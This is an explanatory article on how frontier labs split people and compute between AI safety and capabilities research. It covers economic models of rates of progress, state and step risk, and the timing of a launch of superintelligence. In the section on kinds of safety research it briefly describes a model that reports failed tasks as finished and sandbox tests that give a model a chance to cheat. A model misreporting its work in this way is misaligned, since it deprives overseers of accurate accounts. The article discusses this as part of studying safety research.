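# Relative rates of AI safety and capabilities effort, and the split of compute between them

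## Safety and capabilities as two kinds of progress that depend on effort

AI capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, while AI safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm. The same companies usually do both. Progress in both depends on effort, which here means skilled people's time, computing power and, increasingly, research done by AI systems. Because the two compete for the same staff and machines, the balance between them is now the subject of economic models, company disclosures and policy proposals.

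The concern is that AI systems may become powerful faster than people learn to keep them safe. Whether a given pace of safety research is enough depends largely on how fast capabilities advance, and on whether adding people and computers changes both speeds or only one.

### The two kinds of research and the compute they share

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes capabilities research as training stronger models and testing better methods. A company does the first when it trains a new language model on more text and more chips than its last one, hoping that it will write better code. A small team does the second when it trains dozens of small models, each with a slightly different learning recipe, to find one that reaches the same performance at half the cost.

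Safety research also comes in more than one form. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) separates work that makes a system less likely to cause a catastrophe from work that tells people how dangerous the system is. Suppose a model has learned to report failed tasks as finished. Researchers who retrain it until it reports honestly are changing the system. They are doing alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers are gathering information when they put a model inside a sealed-off copy of a company network, give it an opportunity to cheat, and record what it does. Bostrom points out that this second kind of work is useful only if somebody acts on the results, so a failed test does little good if the company will release the model anyway.

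Safeguards are protective systems in daily operation, such as filters against misuse and monitors that watch what AI agents do. Running them is separate from the research on how to build better ones. In August 2026, one monitor at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked roughly one in 47,000, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026).

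Safety and capabilities research both need compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day provide 24,000 GPU-hours. A frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable models, uses its compute mainly to run finished models for customers, do capabilities research and do safety research. In Gan's account, these uses compete for the same chips, and a unit of compute that goes to safety neither serves a customer nor advances the frontier. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct from one purpose to another. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Moving compute between uses is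 therefore possible, but perhaps not always quick or free.

In his model, Gan assumes a lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into capabilities research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety research therefore gets 5 percent of the lab's total compute, but about 9 percent (5 parts in 55) of its AI R&D compute, which is the compute used for research and model development. A compute share can mislead if readers don't know which total it refers to. Public figures do not always help, because the research organisation Epoch AI sorts AI companies' spending into R&D compute, other compute, staffing and the rest, without separating safety research from capabilities research.

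### Progress per year and progress per unit of effort

One way to forecast safety progress is to assume a certain amount of it per year. In Bostrom's basic model, the chance that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe falls at a steady rate over time, and the problem is to decide how long a wait is worth it. He then lets the rate vary. Progress is moderate until researchers have the system that will finally matter, very rapid for some weeks or months after they get it, still fast for about another year, and then slower and slower as the tractable problems run out. This is much more realistic than a constant rate, but neither version includes the number of researchers or the amount of compute as quantities that anyone could raise or lower.

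In the other kind of forecast, each unit of effort produces a certain amount of progress. Time matters only because people and machines do work as it passes, so doubling the effort gets the same work done sooner.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a safety problem needs 100 researcher-years of work and ten researchers are working on it, so they will finish in ten years. Meanwhile, fifty researchers are building a dangerous new model that needs 400 researcher-years. The model will arrive in eight years, when the safety problem is 80 percent solved. If both sides had twice the staff from the start, the model would arrive in four years, with the safety problem still 80 percent solved.

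| | Original staff | Twice the staff on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model arrives | after 8 years | after 4 years |
| Safety problem solved by then, at 10 percent per year | 80 percent | 40 percent |
| Safety problem solved by then, at 1 percent per researcher-year | 80 percent | 80 percent |

With the original staff, the two forecasts give the same result, so the record can't be used to tell which is right. After the doubling, the world is half as well prepared as before under the per-year forecast, but just as well prepared, and sooner, under the per-effort forecast. If the lab doubles only its safety staff, the per-effort forecast implies that the problem is solved after five years, well before the model arrives. The per-year forecast implies that the new researchers make no difference, which is hard to believe taken literally.

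The example assumes that twice the people do twice the work. Gan assumes diminishing returns for capabilities research. In his scenario, halving its share of compute cuts its pace to about 71 percent of the original, and doubling the share would raise the pace by about 41 percent. If returns diminished in the same way for both safety and capabilities research in the example, the dangerous model would arrive after about 5.7 years instead of four, but the safety problem would still be 80 percent solved by then.

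Effort has been growing very quickly, so the choice between the forecasts matters. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Labour can also grow without hiring. According to IT之家, Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 Claude was leading about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work, up from below 1 percent in February. "Leading" here means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. A forecast that uses the yearly rate of safety progress from 2023 therefore implicitly holds effort at its 2023 level.

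In practice, safety progress is probably a mixture of effort-driven progress, which depends on how much labour and compute people apply, and calendar-time progress, which comes with the passing of time. Adding staff or compute doesn't speed up the second kind. For example, it takes a year to see how a system behaves over a year of use, and a legislature doesn't write rules faster when a lab buys more chips. Gan's model allows for safety progress that needs no dedicated compute. The more of this progress there is, the more a lab gains by slowing capabilities research, and the less it gains by buying extra safety compute.

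In Gan's model, the pace of capabilities research depends on the amount of compute it gets, but the pace of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, regardless of the total. If a lab doubles its total compute and keeps the shares the same, capabilities research speeds up but safety learning does not. At least for growth in total compute, this puts the model closer to the per-year row of the table than one might expect of a paper about how to allocate effort.

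### Hazard, state risk and step risk

Whether speed itself is dangerous depends on the kind of risk. The basic measure of risk is the hazard, the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over one year and about 21 percent over two.

A risk that accumulates in this way, for as long as a situation lasts, is called a state risk. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives asteroids as an example. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. A step risk comes from making a transition, and generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. The entry traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*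 (2014), with a few earlier mentions.

Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a medical comparison that involves two kinds of risk. A patient with severe heart disease runs a small risk of death each day without surgery, and these risks add up. The surgery has its own risk, which the patient faces once. Waiting exposes the patient to more of the daily risk, but it may allow a better surgeon to operate.

The forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. Gan divides the risk from AI into state risk and step risk, which seems a better description for systems already in use. In his model, state risk builds up month by month at each level of capability, because a system in use has repeated chances to do harm, through misuse or by acting against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger system is dangerous in itself, however slowly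 a lab does it.

An invented example shows why the division matters. Suppose a lab needs six months to reach the next level of capability, with a state risk of 1 percent a month on the way and a step risk of 10 percent on arrival. The total chance of catastrophe is about 15 percent. If the lab takes twelve months and learns nothing about safety in the extra time, the total rises to about 20 percent. For the delay to lower the total risk, the lab has to use the extra six months to bring the step risk below about 4.4 percent. That may well be possible, since safety knowledge in Gan's model scales down every later hazard of both kinds, but a delay helps only to the extent that it produces such knowledge.

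### Differential technological development

The idea of steering the relative speeds of technologies is older than the current argument about AI labs. Bostrom (2002) named it differential technological development in *Existential Risks*, a paper about dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that if a technology is feasible and lucrative, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it, and that with something like a self-replicating destructive machine, a single breach of a ban could destroy humanity. But people can affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He concluded that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

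His examples came from outside AI. In nanotechnology, he argued that defences should be in place before many independent powers acquire offensive capabilities. In biotechnology, he argued that governments and scientists should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons as long as possible. He regarded work that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, except for work by countries one considers responsible.

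Bostrom's 2002 list of things to hasten included superintelligence. He acknowledged its dangers, but thought that people would have to face them at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help with other threats, such as nanotechnology. The 2002 principle thus compared AI as a whole with other technologies. Applying it within AI, by treating safety research as the protective technology and capabilities research as the dangerous one, is a further step, and someone could accept the general principle but dispute this use of it.

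*Superintelligence* made the idea a formal principle in 2014, and Bostrom's later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* repeats it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues develop the idea under a slightly different name, differential technology development. They credit it to the book, although the 2002 paper already has both the original name and the argument. Gan describes his model, which moves compute between safety and capabilities, as a quantitative form of the idea. He contrasts it with work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that treats technology as one-dimensional and studies only how fast it should advance.

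### Three ratios that people confuse

A claim that safety is falling behind capabilities, or catching up, may be about inputs, rates of progress, or levels reached.

The ratio of inputs compares the number of people or the amount of compute devoted to safety with that devoted to capabilities. It is the easiest of the three to measure, so it tends to be the one in the news. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the company thinks the public should be able to track, and EconoTimes reported the resulting figure in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. IT之家 reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute does not measure the whole safety effort. A lab could have a third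 of its researchers on safety and still use only a small share of its compute for it.

If capability progresses at rate r and effort-driven safety progresses at rate s, the ratio of rates is s divided by r, the safety progress made per unit of capability progress. This ratio leaves out calendar-time safety progress, which occurs at an additional rate q. The ratio of levels compares the totals accumulated so far, S for safety knowledge and C for capability.

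The ratio of inputs and the ratio of levels can move in opposite directions. Suppose Gan's lab uses 5 percent of its compute on safety and 50 percent on capabilities. S is 50 and C is 100, in arbitrary units, safety gains 1 unit a month and capability gains 4, and q is zero. The lab then doubles its safety share to 10 percent by taking compute from serving customers, which doubles the ratio of inputs from 0.10 to 0.20. If safety work responds to compute as Gan assumes capabilities research does, s rises by about 41 percent, and the ratio of rates rises from 0.25 to 0.35. A year later S is 67 and C is 148, so the ratio of levels has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45. Without the change it would have fallen to 0.42. The company could therefore truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety compute, even though safety was further behind capabilities than a year earlier.

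The units in this example are invented. Benchmarks roughly measure capability, but safety knowledge has no agreed unit, so a ratio of safety to capability means little. It is more useful to ask how much safety knowledge exists when a particular capability arrives. Gan's model takes this approach. Each level of capability has its own danger, and whatever people have learned about safety by the time they reach it scales that danger down.

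## Why the ratio of the two rates matters, and when it does not

If what matters is how much people know about safety when a dangerous AI system arrives, then the speed of safety research matters only relative to the speed of capabilities research. Speeding up both by the same factor changes only the arrival date. This result follows from a few lines of algebra, but it rests on assumptions that several writers reject for different reasons.

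### Safety knowledge when a dangerous system arrives

Let C₀ and S₀ be today's levels of capability and safety knowledge, and let C∗ be a level of capability at which a system could cause a catastrophe. Capability grows by r units a month and safety knowledge by s units a month. Capability therefore reaches C∗ after (C∗ − C₀)/r months. Safety research adds s units in each of those months, so when the dangerous system arrives, safety knowledge stands at

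S₀ + (s/r)(C∗ − C₀).

Call the safety knowledge that developers need at that point S∗. They are ready only if

s/r ≥ (S∗ − S₀)/(C∗ − C₀).

The right-hand side is the safety knowledge still missing, divided by the capability still to come. The two rates appear only as a ratio, so multiplying both by the same factor doesn't change the condition.

Suppose the dangerous system is 100 arbitrary units of capability progress away, capabilities research advances at r = 10 units a month, and safety research advances at s = 2 units a month. The system arrives in ten months, and safety research adds 20 units by then. If both rates double, the system arrives in five months and safety research still adds 20 units. If only s doubles, safety research adds 40 units. It also adds 40 if only r halves, because the system then takes twenty months to arrive.

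The rates don't have to be constant. How much safety knowledge the developers have at C∗ depends on how much they gain for each unit of capability along the way, so if both kinds of research sped up tenfold halfway through, the total would be the same. A forecast that AI systems will soon make AI progress much faster therefore implies that safety will fall behind only if those systems speed up safety research less than capabilities research. Whether they do depends partly on how quickly returns to extra effort diminish in each kind of research.

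### Starting levels and rising requirements

The ratio developers need depends on where they start. If S₀ already exceeds S∗, any ratio is enough for that level of capability. If they are 30 units short with 100 units of capability to go, they need a ratio of 0.3. The lab in the example has only 0.2, but it could reach 0.3 by raising s from 2 to 3 now.

The longer the lab waits to correct the ratio, the higher the ratio it will need. Once capability has covered 50 of the 100 units, the lab has gained 10 units of safety knowledge and needs another 20 in the remaining 50, a ratio of 0.4. If it waits until only 20 units of capability are left, it needs a ratio of 0.7, and s would have to rise to 7 a month.

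A single dangerous level is also a simplification, because a more capable system probably needs more safety knowledge than a less capable one. Suppose the requirement rises by 0.3 units for every unit of capability, and developers start 10 units ahead of it. At a ratio of 0.2, their lead shrinks by 0.1 units for every unit of capability, so they fall behind after 100 units. If both speeds double, they fall behind after five months instead of ten, but at the same level of capability. If the extra safety knowledge required for each further unit of capability keeps rising without limit, developers will eventually fall behind at any constant ratio.

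### Safety progress that only time brings

The derivation leaves out safety progress that comes with calendar time, at a rate q, regardless of spending. With q included, the safety knowledge gained by the time capability reaches C∗ is (C∗ − C₀)(s + q)/r. Multiplying r and s by the same factor now changes this amount, because q stays the same.

| | Months until C∗ | Safety gained if q = 0 | Safety gained if q = 1 |
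|---|---|---|---|
| r = 10, s = 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Both rates doubled | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Both rates halved | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Only s doubled | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Only r halved | 20 | 40 | 60 |

When q is 1, doubling both efforts lowers the gain from 30 to 25, because time contributes 5 units instead of 10 while research still contributes 20. Developers who need 28 more units would be ready at the original speed but not at the doubled one. To keep the gain at 30 while r doubles, they would have to more than double s, from 2 to 5. Halving r is also now better for safety than doubling s, whereas the two were equivalent before.

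Nobody has measured q. People who work on AI do seem to think that it covers important things. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study based on 25 interviews, 17 of the transcripts contain the fear that AI development will outpace people's ability to understand or control it, with regulation and institutions trailing behind. Google DeepMind plans for a similar possibility. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the company treats it as plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research in a feedback loop, and warns that this could leave very little calendar time to react. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

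These are opinions and planning assumptions, so they don't show how large q is, but they do suggest where it matters. The ratio of rates is a good guide if the missing safety knowledge consists of research results, and a poor one if we lack legislation or years of experience with systems in use.

### Serial and parallel research

It might also be impossible to replace a year of waiting with any amount of money. Nate Soares made this argument about alignment research in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment.

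In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that can also run in parallel but take 25 years each, however many people join, so the whole project takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time to align it, even if the world gets all 900 person-years of parallel research in exchange.

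Serial work of this kind is different from q. In the table, a lab can make up for lost calendar time by buying more research, because both add to the same total. In Soares's model it can't, because (C∗ − C₀)/r must also be at least as long as the longest chain of work that nobody can split up, and safety spending doesn't enter into this condition. A good ratio is therefore necessary but not sufficient. If the chain takes eight months, the lab with r = 10 has time for it, but the lab with both rates doubled runs out of time after five months, however many safety researchers it hires.

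Soares was arguing against researchers who defend work that advances capabilities on the ground that it advances alignment more. The simple derivation gives their argument some support. In the example, a project that immediately adds two units of safety and one of capability raises the safety gained at C∗ from 20 to 21.8. Soares replies that such projects mostly produce parallel research, which will be plentiful, and use up serial time, which is the bottleneck.

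He counts much of the study of existing models' behaviour as parallel, since many people can make observations at once. He counts work that needs the right concepts as serial, and compares it to general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, where somebody had to spend years rethinking the foundations. Sometimes a field has to train a new generation on a flawed framework before anyone sees past it. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough however many people take part, and he expects the field to have a handful of years at best after early AGI appears.

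One commenter objected that the post's examples all come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is far easier to split up, as the speed of technical progress in wartime shows. Another replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. Once somebody works that out, they added, a large engineering workforce could do the rest in parallel.

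Another commenter asked whether building AGI also has a serial part, a possibility Soares's toy model doesn't cover. If it does, researchers who do only the parallel part of capabilities work may not make AGI arrive sooner, and the harm that worries Soares would be smaller.

A further reply was that people may not need a complete theory. They could develop methods that are good enough for current systems, use those systems to help align slightly stronger ones, and so on, which the commenter called "alignment escape velocity". This works only if safety stays ahead at every step, so the ratio of the two rates matters again, and the requirement rises with capability.

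Soares's 25 years are also based on human researchers. An AI system that does conceptual work faster than people could work through a chain of ideas in less calendar time. Faster thinking does little to speed up work that has to wait for institutions, so the serial argument seems more likely to keep holding for that work than for theory. But if AI systems speed up the parallel work and leave the conceptual work to people, the problem Soares describes gets worse.

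### Danger that accumulates while people wait

We have so far ignored the risk that comes from waiting. State risk builds up in the months before C∗ arrives, both from AI systems already in use and from dangers, such as nuclear war, that would exist without AI.

If q is zero, any such hazard favours doing everything faster. Doubling both rates halves the exposure along the way and leaves safety knowledge at C∗ unchanged, so the step risk of the dangerous system stays the same. If q is positive, there is a trade-off, because doubling both rates reduces the exposure but raises the step risk. In the example with q = 1, suppose the dangerous system has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on arrival, less one percentage point for each unit of safety gained. Doubling both rates raises that chance from 20 percent to 25 percent.

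If there is also a hazard of 0.5 percent a month along the way, the total chance of catastrophe is about 24 percent at the original speed and 27 percent at the doubled speed, so slower is still better. With a hazard of 2 percent a month, the totals are about 35 and 32 percent, so faster is better. The totals are equal at a hazard of about 1.3 percent a month, or 14 percent a year.

That is a very high hazard if the catastrophe is human extinction. Estimates of today's extinction risk are usually far lower, so in this example dangers other than AI would hardly justify the loss of safety knowledge. State risk from AI systems themselves might be large enough to justify it if people already use dangerous systems and waiting does little to make them safer.

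Dangers from outside AI can also be step risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the combined risk from other inventions, in areas such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, at about 8 percent, and the risk from AI at 10 percent. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could protect people from the other inventions, so they face only the 10 percent risk from AI. If it comes last, they face both risks, about 17 percent in total. The paper also offers a response to this argument for building superintelligence first, which is to delay the other dangerous technologies too. That would give alignment researchers more time without adding to the risk from elsewhere, but it would mean slowing several fields at once.

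### Faster growth and cumulative risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop the case for speed much further, arguing that faster development of technology as a whole usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run.

In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the current level of technology. Cumulative risk is the hazard added up over all future time, and the chance of survival is e raised to minus that number, so a cumulative risk of 0.5 means a 61 percent chance of survival. Multiplying the hazard at each level of technology by the time spent there, then adding up the results, gives the same total. Doubling the speed of technological progress halves the time spent at every level, so cumulative risk falls to 0.25 and the chance of survival rises to 78 percent.

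This holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping for good also makes a catastrophe certain in this model, because the world then stays forever at a level with some hazard.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner change the assumption in the derivation above that waiting has no downside, but keep the assumption that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. "Technology" in their model includes vaccines as well as engineered pathogens, and acceleration brings all of it forward equally.

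The paper gives a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls only with calendar time, as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero. In this case, ignoring the safety progress that comes with calendar time reverses the conclusion.

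In their main model, a government or other planner can give up some consumption to lower the hazard. New technology always makes the world more dangerous unless the planner acts. But it also makes people richer, and richer people lose less by giving up a little consumption and have more to lose by dying. So the planner accepts the growing danger early on and later gives up consumption to reduce it. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer, which they think the evidence supports.

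In their simulation, the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year and starts to fall roughly 25 years from now. The chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a small gain for such a large acceleration, but people who care about the whole future of humanity would value it highly.

They also consider risk that comes from the act of developing technology. Speed doesn't change the total risk if each experiment is equally dangerous however many others happen at the same time, but it raises the risk if running experiments together makes each one more dangerous. A good policy response can still make speed the safer option. This result depends partly on their assumption that one safety measure protects against many experiments at once, which they consider reasonable for wastewater monitoring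 but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

*Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, presents his objection that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, while in practice the most worrying risks probably come from technology. The 2024 version of the model makes the risk depend directly on technology, and its authors believe that this answers his objection.

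Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that fear of losing to a rival can push states to pursue dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. A commenter made this argument in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result about policy may fail if policy is bad enough for long enough, and they cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from optimal.

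In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still hold that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a convincing argument against permanent stagnation, but it is much less useful for deciding whether an AI company should train its next model sooner. Such a company speeds up one technology rather than all of them, and the planner in the simulation takes decades to become rich enough to be careful. If dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years, a temporary failure of policy may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

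### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom also counts a harm from waiting, which is that people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. His 2026 paper asks which launch date for superintelligence would give people alive today the longest life expectancy. He assumes that without superintelligence they would live 40 more years on average, a mortality hazard of 2.5 percent a year. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which raises life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching is better as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years on average gives a life expectancy of about 40 years.

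When people can wait, the chance of catastrophe at launch falls by a fixed fraction g each year. Let k = −ln(1 − g) be the equivalent continuous rate, and let m₀ and m₁ be the mortality hazards before and after a successful launch. Bostrom's formula for the best date then amounts to a rule: launch as soon as the chance of catastrophe is down to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

In Bostrom's model, if safety improves by 10 percent a year, it is best to launch once the risk falls to about 19 percent. The best wait is eight months from a starting risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years from 50 percent. If safety improves by 50 percent a year, it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 3 percent, but that takes only 3.9 years from a starting risk of 50 percent. If safety improves by just 0.1 percent a year, it is best to launch immediately even at a 50 percent risk, because waiting reduces the risk too little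 to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

The ratio of the two rates does not affect this calculation, because safety, like q, improves over calendar time, and the date is the only choice.

The level of capability matters again in Bostrom's model with varying rates of safety progress. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5 percent a year until researchers have the final system, then by 70 percent a year for 0.3 years and 25 percent a year for another year. The 0.3 years cut the risk by about 30 percent, as much as seven years of work before the system exists. If the risk starts at 20 percent and the system would normally arrive in ten years, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to get the system as early as possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

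The ratio s/r in the derivation varies on the way to C∗. If researchers learn most from the final system, slowing down near the end does far more for safety than slowing down now. Soares would disagree, because he doubts that anyone will get much time at that stage. He expects several groups to make the key discoveries at about the same time, and whatever one group tries to keep secret to leak because of poor security.

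Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could fail. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while nobody trains large models, so capability would jump when the pause ended. Such a pause lowers r and then raises it, and developers could have less time at dangerous levels of capability than if they had not paused.

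The best length of a pause also depends on the background death rate. In a scenario with five years to go and an initial risk of 80 percent, Bostrom recommends a pause of 2.2 years. If near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous and double everyone's mortality, this falls to 1.3 years. If medicine alone lowers mortality to the level he hopes for after superintelligence, it rises to 7.4 years.

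The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Commenters on the online version objected that life expectancy leaves out much of what people want, such as a good life for their children or a world that doesn't end. One added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this standard as the whole truth and was examining one component of a more complex moral view. He left the question of which date would minimise the risk to humanity's future for later work.

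*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) does address that question, by weighing the one-off risk of launching AGI against a background hazard to civilisation. As Bostrom describes the model, it is best to wait as long as another year raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background hazard lowers it. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's calculation. Both calculations use the same forecasts about AI, and nearly all of the difference comes from counting only human extinction, instead of the deaths of individual people, as the harm from waiting.

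Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. If safety improves by only 2 percent a year, then under the same rule humanity should launch at a risk of almost 5 percent.

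## How people, compute and AI researchers turn into progress

When a lab doubles the staff and compute it devotes to safety or capabilities research, the speed of that research usually less than doubles. A company can count its staff and compute, but calculating s/r, the ratio of the two rates of progress, also requires an estimate of how each kind of research responds to extra effort. AI systems that do research make the estimate harder, because they turn compute into labour and may speed up one kind of research more than the other.

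### Diminishing returns

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. A simple one is

rate of progress = A × x^ε.

Here x is the input, such as compute, and A is productivity, which covers everything else that affects the rate. The exponent ε is the elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the rate rises when the input rises by one percent. If ε is 1, doubling the input doubles the rate. If ε is 1/2, as Gan assumes for capabilities research, doubling the input raises the rate by 41 percent, and a lab needs four times the input to double the rate.

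There are reasons to expect an elasticity below 1. Researchers run their most promising experiments first, so extra chips go to less promising ones. When more people work at the same time, they duplicate more of each other's work and spend more time coordinating.

Productivity can also fall over time as a field uses up its easier discoveries, so the field has to keep adding effort to maintain a steady pace. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that the chip industry had come to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density at the usual pace.

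Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2014 that total progress in many fields grows roughly with the logarithm of total effort. Suppose nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Then it is about as likely to need between 100 and 200 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 2,000, so each doubling of total effort has about the same chance of solving it. A field with many such problems will solve about the same number with each doubling, whether its total effort grows from 500 to 1,000 researcher-years or from 1,000 to 2,000. The argument is weaker for problems whose difficulty people can already judge.

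If this is right, extra effort tends to achieve more in a neglected field. Suppose 1,000 researcher-years have gone into safety research so far and 10,000 into capabilities research. Another 100 would increase the total by 10 percent in safety but by only 1 percent in capabilities, so they would probably achieve more in safety.

But logarithmic returns also limit the benefit of a one-off transfer. If effort in both fields grows at the same exponential rate, both double equally often, and a permanent doubling of safety staff eventually gives safety research one extra doubling. After that, it advances no faster than it would have without the extra staff. A lasting improvement in the ratio of rates would require safety effort to keep growing faster than capabilities effort.

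### Moving five points of compute

The lab in the earlier example uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Suppose it moves five percentage points from capabilities to safety, which leaves capabilities research with 45 percent and gives safety research 10 percent, and that the elasticity is 1/2 for both.

Safety compute has doubled, so the safety rate is multiplied by √2, a rise of about 41 percent. Capabilities compute has fallen by a tenth, so the capability rate is multiplied by √0.9, a fall of about 5 percent. The ratio of the safety rate to the capability rate therefore rises by about 49 percent, although the ratio of safety compute to capabilities compute has risen by 122 percent.

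The result depends on the elasticities:

| Elasticity of safety research | Elasticity of capabilities research | Safety rate | Capability rate | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +100% | −10% | +122% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | +41% | −5% | +49% |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | +41% | −3% | +45% |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | +19% | −5% | +25% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | +19% | −3% | +22% |

The elasticity of safety research matters much more here, because the transfer doubles the compute for safety but takes only a tenth of the compute for capabilities. The transfer is worthwhile for a lab that starts with little safety compute, but each further transfer helps less. At elasticities of 1/2, moving another five percentage points would raise the ratio by about 30 percent.

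If the elasticities are unequal, growth in total compute also changes the ratio of the safety rate to the capabilities rate. Suppose the elasticity is 1/4 for safety and 1/2 for capabilities, and the lab quadruples its total compute without changing the shares. Capabilities research then goes twice as fast and safety research only 41 percent faster, so the ratio falls by 29 percent. To keep the ratio constant, the lab would have to raise its safety compute sixteenfold, which means raising the safety share from 5 to 20 percent of the larger total. A fixed share keeps the ratio constant only if the elasticities are equal and nothing else changes the productivity of either kind of research.

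An elasticity for safety research is hard to estimate because safety knowledge has no agreed unit. The value of 1/2 is convenient for examples, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### How far people can replace compute

Compute is only one of the inputs. A researcher with no chips can't test ideas, and chips with nobody to plan the experiments are useless too. The simplest formula with both inputs, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, multiplies them together, each raised to its own power. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, uses a version of it that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested:

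rate of progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With these exponents, doubling a lab's labour speeds up its progress by 46 percent, and doubling its compute speeds it up by 37 percent. Doubling the rate of progress with labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. "Labour" here means the effective working speed of the researchers, including any help they get from AI.

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that a lab can always make up for a shortage of chips with more labour, though each further chip it lacks takes more labour to replace. A more general formula lets us vary how easily one can replace the other. Kwa's examples of the extremes are butter and margarine, which can replace each other, and left and right shoes, where more of one without the other barely helps. If researchers and compute are like shoes, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do unless compute grows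 too.

It isn't clear whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements in AI research. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour were substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in another that accounted for the growing scale of frontier experiments. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle the question, particularly as AI now does some of the labour.

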